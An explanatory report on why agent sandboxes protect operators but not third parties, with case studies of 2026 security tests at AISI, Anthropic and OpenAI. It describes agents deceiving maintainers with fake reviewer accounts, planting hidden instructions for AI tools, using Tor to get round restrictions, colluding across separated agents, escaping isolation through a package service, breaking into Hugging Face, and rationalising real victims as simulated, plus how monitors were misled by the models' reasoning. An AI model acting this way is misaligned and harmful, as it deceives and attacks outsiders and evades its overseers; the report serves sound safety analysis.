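# Preventing AI agents from harming third parties when sandboxing protects only the host

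## What a sandbox protects and whom it leaves exposed

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can read, change or reach on the computer that runs it. Engineers have long run untrusted software in sandboxes, and some now do the same with AI agents. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model picks an action, such as a shell command or a web request, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads. This repeats until the model finishes the task or hits a step limit.

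An agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and holds the accounts it runs under. The host is the computer, network and accounts on which the operator runs the agent. Most operators rent the model from a model provider, a company that serves it over the internet and logs each call against the operator's account. Others download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and run without the developer's servers, so no provider sees the calls. A third party, or outsider, is anyone the agent affects who neither runs it nor agreed to deal with it, such as the owner of a website it visits, a volunteer who maintains a software project it sends code to, or a stranger who receives its email.

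A good sandbox protects the operator well but gives third parties very little protection, because almost every rule in it concerns something the operator owns.

### What the isolation rules restrict

Process isolation is the oldest layer. The operating system gives each running program, or process, its own memory and its own open files and connections, so that one program cannot read another's. A sandbox built on this also limits the agent's process to a chosen set of folders and hides the machine's other programs from it. All these processes still share one kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape the sandbox.

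A virtual machine removes that shared part by giving the agent a whole simulated computer with its own kernel. To reach the host, the agent would have to break the simulation software. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) builds a sandbox for coding agents this way and notes that cloud companies use the same kind of small virtual machine to run code they do not trust.

Privilege separation divides a system into parts that each hold only the permissions they need. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) described it for operating system services, where one programming error could give a remote attacker control of the whole machine. After the split, an error in an unprivileged part no longer gives the attacker the privileges of the rest. Agent products apply the idea to keys and passwords. Docker, a company that makes tools for running programs in isolation, sells a sandbox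 that keeps the operator's keys outside the virtual machine. A proxy on the host adds them to outgoing requests. The agent can also ask the host for signatures made with the operator's private login key without seeing the key. A hijacked agent therefore cannot steal the credentials, but it can still act in the operator's name.

Docker, OpenAI and GitHub all explain these rules by the risks to the user. Docker lists five layers of isolation (a separate kernel, the network, the container software, the project folder and the credentials) and presents all of them as protection for "your host system". It warns that the agent can still affect "you" through shared resources and permitted network channels. The risks listed in OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the guide to network settings for the coding agent Codex, also fall on the user: hidden instructions in a web page, leaked code or secrets,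 malware or vulnerabilities in the agent's output, and licence problems. GitHub, which hosts software projects, justifies the firewall around its Copilot agent as a way to keep the user's code from leaking.

This gap reflects the history of computer security rather than carelessness. The field grew up around the question of who may access or change what a machine holds. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a classic of the field, is about protecting computer-stored information from unauthorised use or modification, a problem that doesn't include harm to a stranger's server. Even *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), which formally models the boundary of a test environment, classifies anything that gets out despite the controls as "residual risk".

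Prasakis is an exception. He separates a south boundary, between the sandbox and the host, from a north boundary, between the sandbox and every other machine. The north boundary is explicitly meant to protect outsiders from the agent as well as keep the user's data in. But eight of the nine design goals he implemented concern the south boundary, and the ninth is a switch that cuts outbound traffic. He left permitting chosen destinations and logging the addresses an agent contacts for later. Other products already offer both features, and this was a student project about ease of use, so he seems to have postponed them more because of its priorities than because they are difficult to build.

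Many agents run without a sandbox. In Prasakis's informal survey, only 26 of 68 users of coding agents currently used one, though a third of the respondents worked in security.

### A flood that breaks no rule

Suppose an operator asks a coding agent to build a tool that collects opening hours from a small museum's website. The agent runs in a virtual machine that nothing can escape. It can contact only the addresses on an allowlist, and the operator has included the museum's address because the task needs it.

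The agent writes a script and leaves it running. The script retries immediately whenever a response is slow, and it soon sends 5,000 requests an hour. The museum's server builds one page at a time and takes one second for each, so it can serve only 3,600 an hour. As the server falls behind, visitors wait or get error messages, and more responses are slow enough to trigger retries.

Nothing has gone wrong on the host. The agent stayed in its virtual machine, read only the project folder and used no password. It connected only to permitted destinations. The operator's log would show a long run of successful, authorised requests, and perhaps nobody would read it.

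The museum, by contrast, can see the traffic and the network address it comes from, but nothing that connects the traffic to an agent, an operator or a model account. It also has no obvious place to object. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about agent systems and found that 37 clearly showed how the system records what an agent does, while only one clearly showed how anybody could contest an action. These counts cover only what the documents make visible, and developers may have controls they do not publish. The paper points out that a delegated task often affects people other than the person who delegated it, and that an operator can have a complete record of an action while the person it harmed has not been told about it and has no way to get it corrected.

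A sandbox may even make the museum's position slightly worse. *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account by Anthropic, reports that users of the company's coding agent approved about 93% of its permission requests. Adding a sandbox then cut those requests by 84%, and Anthropic argues that a tight perimeter lets operators relax their oversight. That is sensible for the host, but the museum loses a person who might have noticed the script. That person was probably never much of a safeguard, though, if they approved 93% of requests.

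### Why operators cannot simply cut the connections

An agent with no network access could not have flooded anyone, but it also could not have done the job. Modern software consists largely of packages that other people wrote, and a coding agent has to download them before it can run or test anything. GitHub's agent firewall therefore allows access to the main package collections by default. OpenAI turns off internet access by default once a Codex task has been set up, but offers a preset allowlist of about 70 domains for common dependencies and an option for unrestricted access. The need for network access is even clearer for agents that book travel or answer email, because their whole task is contact with other people.

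An agent that relies on a model provider's servers cannot be totally isolated. The cut-off switch in Prasakis's sandbox blocks every network address except the provider's, because the agent needs the model to choose its next action.

An agent can do harm through a single permitted address. Anthropic describes a case, reported to it by outside researchers, in which a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions for its desktop agent, Cowork, and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's own address was on the allowlist. Anthropic's engineers had thought of an allowlist as a filter on destinations, but concluded that each entry is better understood as granting access to every function available at that destination.

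The victim there was the user, but the same lesson applies to outsiders. OpenAI's ready-made list includes GitHub, where millions of strangers keep their projects. An agent that can download a library from the site can also post comments and submit code there, unless another rule stops it. OpenAI offers a rule that allows requests that fetch data and blocks those that send it. This would stop most unwanted posts, but it would not help the museum, because a flood of page requests consists entirely of fetching.

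*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026), which compares that year's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, distinguishes between whether a machine can reach an address and whether anyone has authorised it to act there. A network rule can control only whether the machine can reach the address. In July 2026, a model that the UK AI Security Institute was testing submitted malicious code to a real software project, using internet access that the testers had deliberately left on.

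### A cost outside the arrangement

Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on people outside the arrangement that produces it. The operator gets the finished tool and the model provider gets its fee, but the museum suffers the outage. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) call such harm an "externality of action" when an agent causes it.

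Firms that don't bear all the harm from an activity usually do too much of it and take too little care. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) gives a simple model of a firm that deploys AI and may suffer a security breach. The firm's own expected loss is *p* × *L*, the probability of a breach times its cost to the firm. If outsiders lose *e* times as much, the total expected loss is (1 + *e*) × *p* × *L*. With *e* = 3, the total is four dollars for every dollar the firm expects to lose, and the firm may deploy more AI than it would if it bore the full loss.

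That formula fits a breach that hurts the firm too. It does not fit the museum, because the operator there loses nothing, and no multiple of zero will produce the museum's loss. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a model of software that acts through a user's account, handles such cases better. It subtracts a separate cost *K* from the gains of the user, the agent's developer and the platform:

*K* = ρ₀ / (1 + ρ₁ × *i*)

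Here ρ₀ is the baseline risk, *i* is the developer's investment in the agent, and ρ₁ measures how well that investment reduces the risk. If ρ₀ = 100 and ρ₁ = 1, the cost *K* is 100 with no investment, 50 with one unit, and 25 with three units. The first unit therefore saves other people 50. A developer who does not pay *K* ignores that saving and invests less than would be best for everyone combined.

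Better sandboxing reduces the losses that the operator already had every reason to prevent, but it does not give the operator more reason to prevent losses to outsiders. To reduce those losses, either someone has to impose a control the operator would not have chosen, or a party that can reduce the losses has to bear them.

### Accidents and attacks

Which safeguards will work depends heavily on what the operator wants. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) divides outward harm by the operator's intent. Unintentional harm comes from the agent of a benign operator who did not seek the result. In one of the paper's examples, which is the museum's problem at a larger scale, a misconfigured price-monitoring agent sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for everybody else. In another, a firm tells an agent to reduce cancellations,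 and the agent finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates until it is harassing customers.

Intentional harm occurs when a hostile operator deploys an agent to cause it. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's coding agent to spy on roughly thirty targets, and a lone operator who used that agent together with an OpenAI model to break into several Mexican government bodies.

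Some cases fall between the two. A web page with hidden instructions can turn a well-meaning operator's agent against someone else, so the hostile party is not the operator. Chocron and colleagues count this as unintentional, which seems right for practical purposes because their division is about how the operator will behave once somebody tries to intervene. A benign operator who learns of the flood will usually stop the script, while a hostile one will filter the agent's inputs, open new accounts and carry on. The victim often cannot tell which kind of operator is responsible.

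In both cases, the victim has a record of the harmful actions and the model provider has a log of the model calls under an account name, but neither can match the two alone. Chocron and colleagues propose a protocol for matching them, though only for agents that use a hosted model.

### Four remedies and five questions

Measures against outward harm fall into four kinds, all older than AI agents. Egress control is any rule on traffic leaving a machine or network, such as one that blocks, slows or redirects it. An abuse report is a complaint from an affected party to whoever controls the source of the harm. A takedown is an operation by police, companies or courts that disables the infrastructure behind an attack. Liability makes someone pay for the damage afterwards, which gives them a reason to prevent it. Much of the experience with these measures comes from earlier problems on the internet,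 above all from botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers controlled by an attacker. Whether that experience transfers to agents depends on five questions.

1. Where is the control point? A control point is a place where one party can stop many harmful actions at once, such as the server that commands a botnet or the account through which an agent calls its model. The museum controls only its own server, and can do no more than refuse traffic after it arrives.
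2. Who pays, and who benefits? A limit on outgoing requests costs the operator some effort and protects strangers. Operators have little reason to set one unless somebody requires it or rewards it.
3. Must someone identify the operator first? Linking a harmful action to the account, operator or provider behind it is called attribution. A limit on outgoing requests works without it, while a lawsuit cannot name a defendant until it is done.
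4. Is it fast enough? If the script starts in the evening, it will have sent 50,000 requests before anyone at the museum reads a complaint ten hours later.
5. Does it still work against a hostile operator or an open-weight model? A hostile operator can delete any limit on a machine he controls, and an agent that runs on a downloaded model has no provider account to suspend.

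## Agents that attacked outsiders without escaping a sandbox

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, and Anthropic each discovered that agents in security tests had attacked real people and companies. None of the agents had to break out of a sandbox, because their internet connections had been left open, on purpose in AISI's case and by mistake in Anthropic's.

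The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a tester hides a secret, the flag, on a simulated network and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. Developers use these exercises to learn how much damage a malicious user could do with a model, so they usually switch off the filters that stop ordinary customers from using it for hacking. The agent is told to attack, so outsiders are safe only if it attacks nothing beyond the simulated network.

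### AISI's test with the internet switched on

AISI carried out 122 runs with seven models to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. Of these runs, 43 used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked inside a virtual machine with open internet access, because it needed to download tools and a human attacker would have the same access. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions that went beyond the exercise, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

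In the worst run, an agent running Mythos 5 found an open-source project on GitHub by searching for words related to its task, and apparently mistook it for part of the exercise. The agent submitted a change that contained malicious code. If the maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, had accepted the change, the code could have spread to everyone who used the software. Security engineers call this a supply-chain attack.

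To argue its case, the agent then opened a second account that posed as an independent reviewer, and it emailed both of the project's maintainers under false names. It also planted hidden instructions for any AI coding tools that might read them. A member of the public who distrusted the code ran it in their own isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. SC Media reports that when Sinan Can Demir, an outsider, warned a maintainer that the change contained malware, the agent used the second account to try to discredit him. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning in AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison (2026), the agent planned to post the second account's comment a few minutes after its own denial so that the support would look independent. The maintainer refused the change.

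Agents in other runs did less. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise. It included instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with six outside providers and got past four tests meant to keep bots out. It then put a hostile server online, but the attack failed.

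No agent left its virtual machine, and AISI states that none tried to break out or attack AISI's internal systems. The technical report attributes the attacks to AISI's decision to allow internet access. Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted network access at all, and he found the attacks on real targets unsurprising given that choice. AISI adds that faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe the exercise had no legitimate solution. The faulty instructions can't fully explain the attacks, because some agents attacked outsiders even when they had everything they needed.

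On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Within an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and the worst run had lasted more than 34 hours.

The detection was lucky, because general monitoring of AISI's network picked up the unusual route the agent used, not the content it was sending. An agent that posted the same comments and emails over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents at AISI, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had different causes, but that nobody was monitoring the agents in any of them.

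AISI told GitHub what had happened before publishing its account on 4 August. GitHub helped it remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had dealt with. AISI also contacted the other affected parties. It found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being careful.

### Four attacks that nobody had noticed

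Anthropic began looking for similar cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents across six runs. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in records that the first search had missed. Anthropic disclosed it in September, after a wider scan of about 481 million records had found nothing else as serious.

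All four incidents took place in environments built by Irregular, a company that designs security tests. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The instructions also did not limit where the model could look for the flag. OpenAI reports a similar fault in tests of its own models at Irregular, where a model attacked a real website because the site's address matched the name of the fictional target.

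In only one of Anthropic's four incidents did the attack end because the model decided to stop.

| Model | What the outsiders suffered | How the attack ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The agent took login details and several hundred rows of data from a company whose name resembled the fictional target's, and deleted a user's account | The company's system stopped responding |
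| Claude Mythos 5 | Fifteen systems installed a malicious package; the agent used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database | The session ran out of time |
| An internal research model | The agent broke into one company's system, downloaded files and installed a remote-control script | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The agent took administrator control of an outsider's machine, weakened its settings and read one person's personal information | The session used up its allowance of text |

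Mythos 5 published its package on PyPI, the public collection from which most Python programmers install software. PyPI's security systems removed it within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the package belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them, so the attack could easily have done more harm.

The outsiders waited a long time to hear about the attacks. Anthropic identified the first three incidents on 24 July and quickly sent out notices, on 27 July. But the earliest of those attacks dated from April, so at least one organisation had gone nearly three months without knowing about it. The victim of the January attack waited more than six months. At the time of its July account, Anthropic had been able to reach only two of the first three organisations. Neither had detected anything, so a remedy that depends on victims complaining would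 not have helped them.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, on the grounds that the models had believed their targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that it should not have based such strong claims on the models' stated beliefs.

A reversal like that is a good reason for outside review, since most of the evidence comes from the organisations responsible for the tests. METR, an independent evaluator, has an agreement with Anthropic that gives it access to the transcripts and to staff for an initial eight weeks. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR.

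### Telling the model that its target is real

If models reliably refused to harm strangers, that would protect outsiders at every destination the agent could reach, and nobody would have to identify the operator first. AISI had been relying on something like this. It didn't instruct the agents to leave the open internet alone, because with earlier models it was not clear that they needed the instruction.

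Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the attack on the open-source project. On a long task, the record of an agent's work eventually becomes too long for the model to read at once, so the surrounding software replaces it with a summary and the model continues from there. The researchers produced such a summary from just before the malicious code went in, edited it, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program, without internet access, simulated the replies from GitHub and everyone else.

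They applied up to 16 edits, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, or that the agent was on the real internet. They also asked the model directly whether the attack would harm anyone. After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Its behaviour did not change, and with all 16 edits it continued the attack in every sample.

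The researchers then added a section that explicitly told the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples, down from every sample without the prohibition. This suggests that prohibiting attacks prevents many more of them than giving the model information about the victim. But a 12% failure rate is poor for a rule protecting strangers, especially when testers run the same exercise hundreds of times. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such a rule would normally appear in the operator's instructions, which the model might take more seriously than a summary.

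Six of the seven models in the replay frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would hurt real people. The exception was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

### Evidence that the models explained away

Anthropic examined how Mythos 5 came to treat the real internet as a simulation. Its researchers showed fresh copies of the model the responses that the agent had received from outside systems during the PyPI incident, one at a time. The fresh copies judged 79% of the responses to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion at about 1% of its steps. It described the responses as part of the simulation at 72% of its steps and did not address the question at the rest.

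Early on, the model noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly for the strange reason that the systems gave the year as 2026. When security companies' scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted characters. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar reasoning in the replay, where Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, although human programmers keep such files too. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

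Both groups think the model was reasoning towards whatever conclusion would let it finish the task. A more innocent explanation for part of the gap is that the original, unlike the fresh copies, had read an instruction saying there was no internet access, which gave it some reason to be sceptical. Anthropic also notes that much of its models' training takes place in simulations, which may incline them to assume they are in one when unsure. But neither point explains the AISI replay, in which Mythos 5 attacked even when it said the victim was real.

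Anthropic also replayed the PyPI incident with a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when this message was the last thing it read before its next step, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since reading it. This suggests that if an operator states the limits only at the start of a thousand-step task, they will have little effect by the end.

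The timing may also explain why Anthropic's results appear to conflict with AISI's. Anthropic found that a single line stating that a server was live on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from uploading the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns the model looked for a simulated alternative. That line was in the most recent output, whereas AISI's edits were in a summary that the model then continued from.

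When asked, Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company 89% of the time, but it assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Adding a registration record that showed a years-old business made no difference. When a notice from the company's own system said that access was not permitted, the share of reruns in which the agent touched that system fell from about 69% to about 23%. The share in which it changed data, tried to get around a login or scanned the system fell from about 21% to 2%.

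This result is encouraging for outsiders because they can put up a notice themselves. But it comes from one model in one situation, and Mythos 5 might have mistaken the same notice for part of a simulated environment.

### The run in which a model stopped

The internal research model lost its assigned target when the test environment shut that machine down on schedule. It then wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet and attacked neighbouring systems. Hundreds of steps later, it recognised the name of a real company, classified the company as out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic cautiously presented this as a sign that more advanced models might behave better.

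The company later reran the episode from the moment of recognition, for up to ten further actions each time. The model backed off in only 5.5% of the reruns, and it never backed off when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one. The name therefore mattered, but the outcome in the real run was mostly luck. Because the reruns ended after at most ten actions, the model might have stopped later, and nobody knows how much damage it would have done first.

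Giving the model a way to quit worked much better than giving it a chance to recognise the victim. Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end a broken task with a command, without penalty, if it gave a valid reason. In every rerun, the research model gave up within four turns of finding that its target was gone. When the researchers started the reruns from a later point, with the model already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of cases.

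The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, identified the task as now impossible and tried on its own to abort. The command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured it. The model tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into an outsider's machine. A working abort command might have prevented the break-in and would have had almost no downside for the operator.

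### Whether newer models are safer

To find out whether the July attack was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises and measured how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic ran a comparable test in which its own models could succeed only by going outside the permitted scope, and counted any severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. AISI's results are in the middle column and Anthropic's are on the right.

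| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Took at least one severely harmful action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | not tested |

Mythos 5 does far worse than its successors in both tests, which is evidence that the later models improved. The size of the improvement is unknown, because Mythos 5.1 scores 0.3% or 33% depending on what counts as harm and how hard the tester pushes the model. Anthropic warns that its automated tester actively tries to provoke bad behaviour. Neither figure is an estimate of how often agents attack outsiders in ordinary use.

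The newer Anthropic models also suspected that their behaviour was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the later models have become more considerate or just better at noticing a test. GPT-6 Astra, on the other hand, may attack less when it thinks the victims are real, since it stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated.

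A low score can reflect practical obstacles rather than restraint. When GPT-5.5 failed to complete an attack, it mainly cited such obstacles in its reasoning, such as an account it could not open. The same was true of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. The other models mostly gave up because they judged the attack harmful or out of scope. A model held back by practical obstacles will presumably attack more as it becomes more capable. The OpenAI models in the table fit that pattern, with rates rising from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

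### What Anthropic and AISI have changed

Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but it now says that leaving one kind of task out of the model's training was a mistake. It had trained two versions of the model, one of them partly on deliberately impossible tasks, in which the model earned a reward only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. Employees found the version trained without these tasks much more usable, and the company's tests showed that it behaved only slightly worse, so that version became Mythos 5.

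A later experiment supports that judgement. Anthropic resumed training from a midway point with a wider range of such tasks, then scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The average was about 5.2 at the midpoint, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version with the extra tasks. The company has since expanded this part of its training and says it will not accept the same compromise in more powerful models.

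The original choice gave users a more convenient model but put some of the risk on companies that had never heard of it. Anthropic did not know this at the time, having seen only weak signs of it in tests. But the decision involved people who found the model more usable and none of the outsiders at risk.

The other changes assume that a model may misbehave anyway. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor that watches tests as they run. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models without the usual filters to follow a set of rules:

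- Cut off internet access by default, and check before every test that it really is off.
- Confirm that the exercise has a solution.
- State the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment that may turn out to be false.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and end any run that goes out of scope.

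AISI is adding finer network controls and live monitoring to its exercises, and staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. AISI (2026) says a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. One of Anthropic's existing monitors, which reviews records after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident. The model kept writing that everything was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

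The filters that Anthropic normally runs on its released models did better. In retrospective tests, they would have blocked all three incidents that the company studied in depth, within the opening instructions, because those described a hacking exercise. But these filters run on the provider's servers, so they cannot stop an agent that uses an open-weight model.

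## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Unlike AISI and Anthropic, OpenAI had not given its test agents an open internet connection, but in July 2026 they broke into Hugging Face and misused other third parties' systems along the way. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must turn a known software weakness into a working attack. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release. As is usual in such tests, it had switched off the filters it applies to customers.

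The agents had no direct internet access, but they got out through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that OpenAI let them use to download software packages. The service was the only outbound path OpenAI had permitted, so the test's isolation depended on it. Agents had already got out through it in May. In early July, staff rebuilt the service and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached a public website at 00:06 UTC that night. Even an indirect path can endanger outsiders if the software at the other end can reach the internet.

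Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had exercises that were impossible to solve.

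Hugging Face believed that the agents were looking for the solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents already had the answers and were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked, in case the scoring software checked how they had obtained them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the software made no such check, so the attack could not have improved any score.

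Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One noted in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal. Similarly, in AISI's replay, models attacked people they had just described as real. Some of OpenAI's agents refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

### Who suffered, and how

Hugging Face suffered most. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of its production workers, the machines that process datasets for its users. They took complete control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, its private network and its staff messaging system. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to having administrator access across several groups of servers.

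Some of Hugging Face's own defenses worked. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes two failed attempts to enter the main production database, which accepted connections only from approved addresses. The agents also proposed a change to the company's code, but it never reached a release.

The attack did fairly little harm to Hugging Face's customers. According to the company's technical report, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents read customer content in only five datasets, all apparently related to hacking tests. But the agents copied some private data into public datasets on the platform, so the data's owners lost control over who could see it.

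The clean-up took a lot of work even where the agents had done no damage. They had scattered test code through the systems that responders could not distinguish from real malware. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem for security chiefs, writes for the training organisation SANS that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

The second victim was a customer of Modal, a company that rents out cloud computing. The customer had put an application online without requiring a login. The agents took it over on 9 July and used it as their base for attacking Hugging Face. They did not compromise Modal's own platform (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

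The third was a user of a storage service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". The agents found this user's login details in a public archive of leaked text. From 9 to 13 July they used the account to store stolen credentials and files for their attacks. OpenAI found no sign of wider damage to the service.

These two victims lost less than Hugging Face, but a hurried investigator might have blamed them for the break-in, because the attack appeared to come from the Modal customer's application and the storage user's account.

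In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had used one account on each of four other services during the incident, and had used two of the accounts only to read data. The agents also used 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens, which work like passwords. They had found the tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. Anyone could have found them there, so Hugging Face could have cancelled them without knowing anything about OpenAI or its agents.

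### Ten days to find the operator

Hugging Face ended the attack without knowing who was behind it. The two companies worked out the connection a week later.

| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 to 13 | Suffers the intrusion, detects it and shuts the agents out | Keeps the tests running, unaware of the attack |
| 16 | Discloses the intrusion publicly, without knowing whose model was responsible | Has no reason yet to suspect its own agents |
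| 17 | Receives OpenAI's enquiry | Asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 | Continues its investigation | Receives an alert about its own network at 12:03 UTC and starts stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 | Tells OpenAI that it has already replaced two of the stolen credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and gets in touch |
| 21 | Works with OpenAI on the investigation | Announces that its models were responsible |

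Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights the odd way OpenAI discovered its own role. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because an attacker had stolen them. Hugging Face's investigation had also found two other matching clues, the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package service.

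Until then, each company had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face could see the commands, the stolen credentials and the machines they came from. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous system that seemed to be built on a tool for security research, and says the model might have been either a hosted one that somebody had tricked into misbehaving or an unrestricted open-weight one. Both guesses were wrong. The attack came from an internal test at OpenAI, which Hugging Face had little reason to suspect.

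OpenAI had the agents' reasoning and messages, in which the agents openly named Hugging Face. Live credentials from Hugging Face's production systems were on the agents' message board by 05:04 on 11 July. But none of OpenAI's monitors was reading the agents' reasoning in these tests.

OpenAI explains that the alert on 19 July went off because the agents had attacked its own infrastructure, so this alert didn't come from the attack on Hugging Face either. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone and kept attacking outsiders, it would not have gone off. OpenAI's alarms protected the host, much like the sandbox rules described earlier.

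Either company could probably have connected the attack to OpenAI's agents sooner. By 17 July, OpenAI had read that autonomous agents had attacked Hugging Face from a large number of short-lived sandboxes, and it had launched tens of thousands of hacking agents the week before. Searching the agents' messages for Hugging Face's name would have turned up the stolen credentials. Hugging Face could have sent the name of the storage account to the major AI developers and asked whether any of them recognised it, and a single match at OpenAI would have been enough.

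This would have stopped the tests about three days earlier, before the agents took administrator control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems on 19 July. It would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which had already shut the agents out.

The case was also unusually easy because OpenAI was the operator, the host's owner and the model provider, so one company held every record on the agents' side. OpenAI also came forward as soon as it recognised the credentials, which a hostile operator would not do. Chocron and colleagues cite the incident in their proposal for matching victims' records with providers' logs, though those records usually belong to separate companies.

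Authorities could pursue OpenAI once it had identified itself as the source of the attack. The Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed the company in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents.

### Warnings that did not stop the tests

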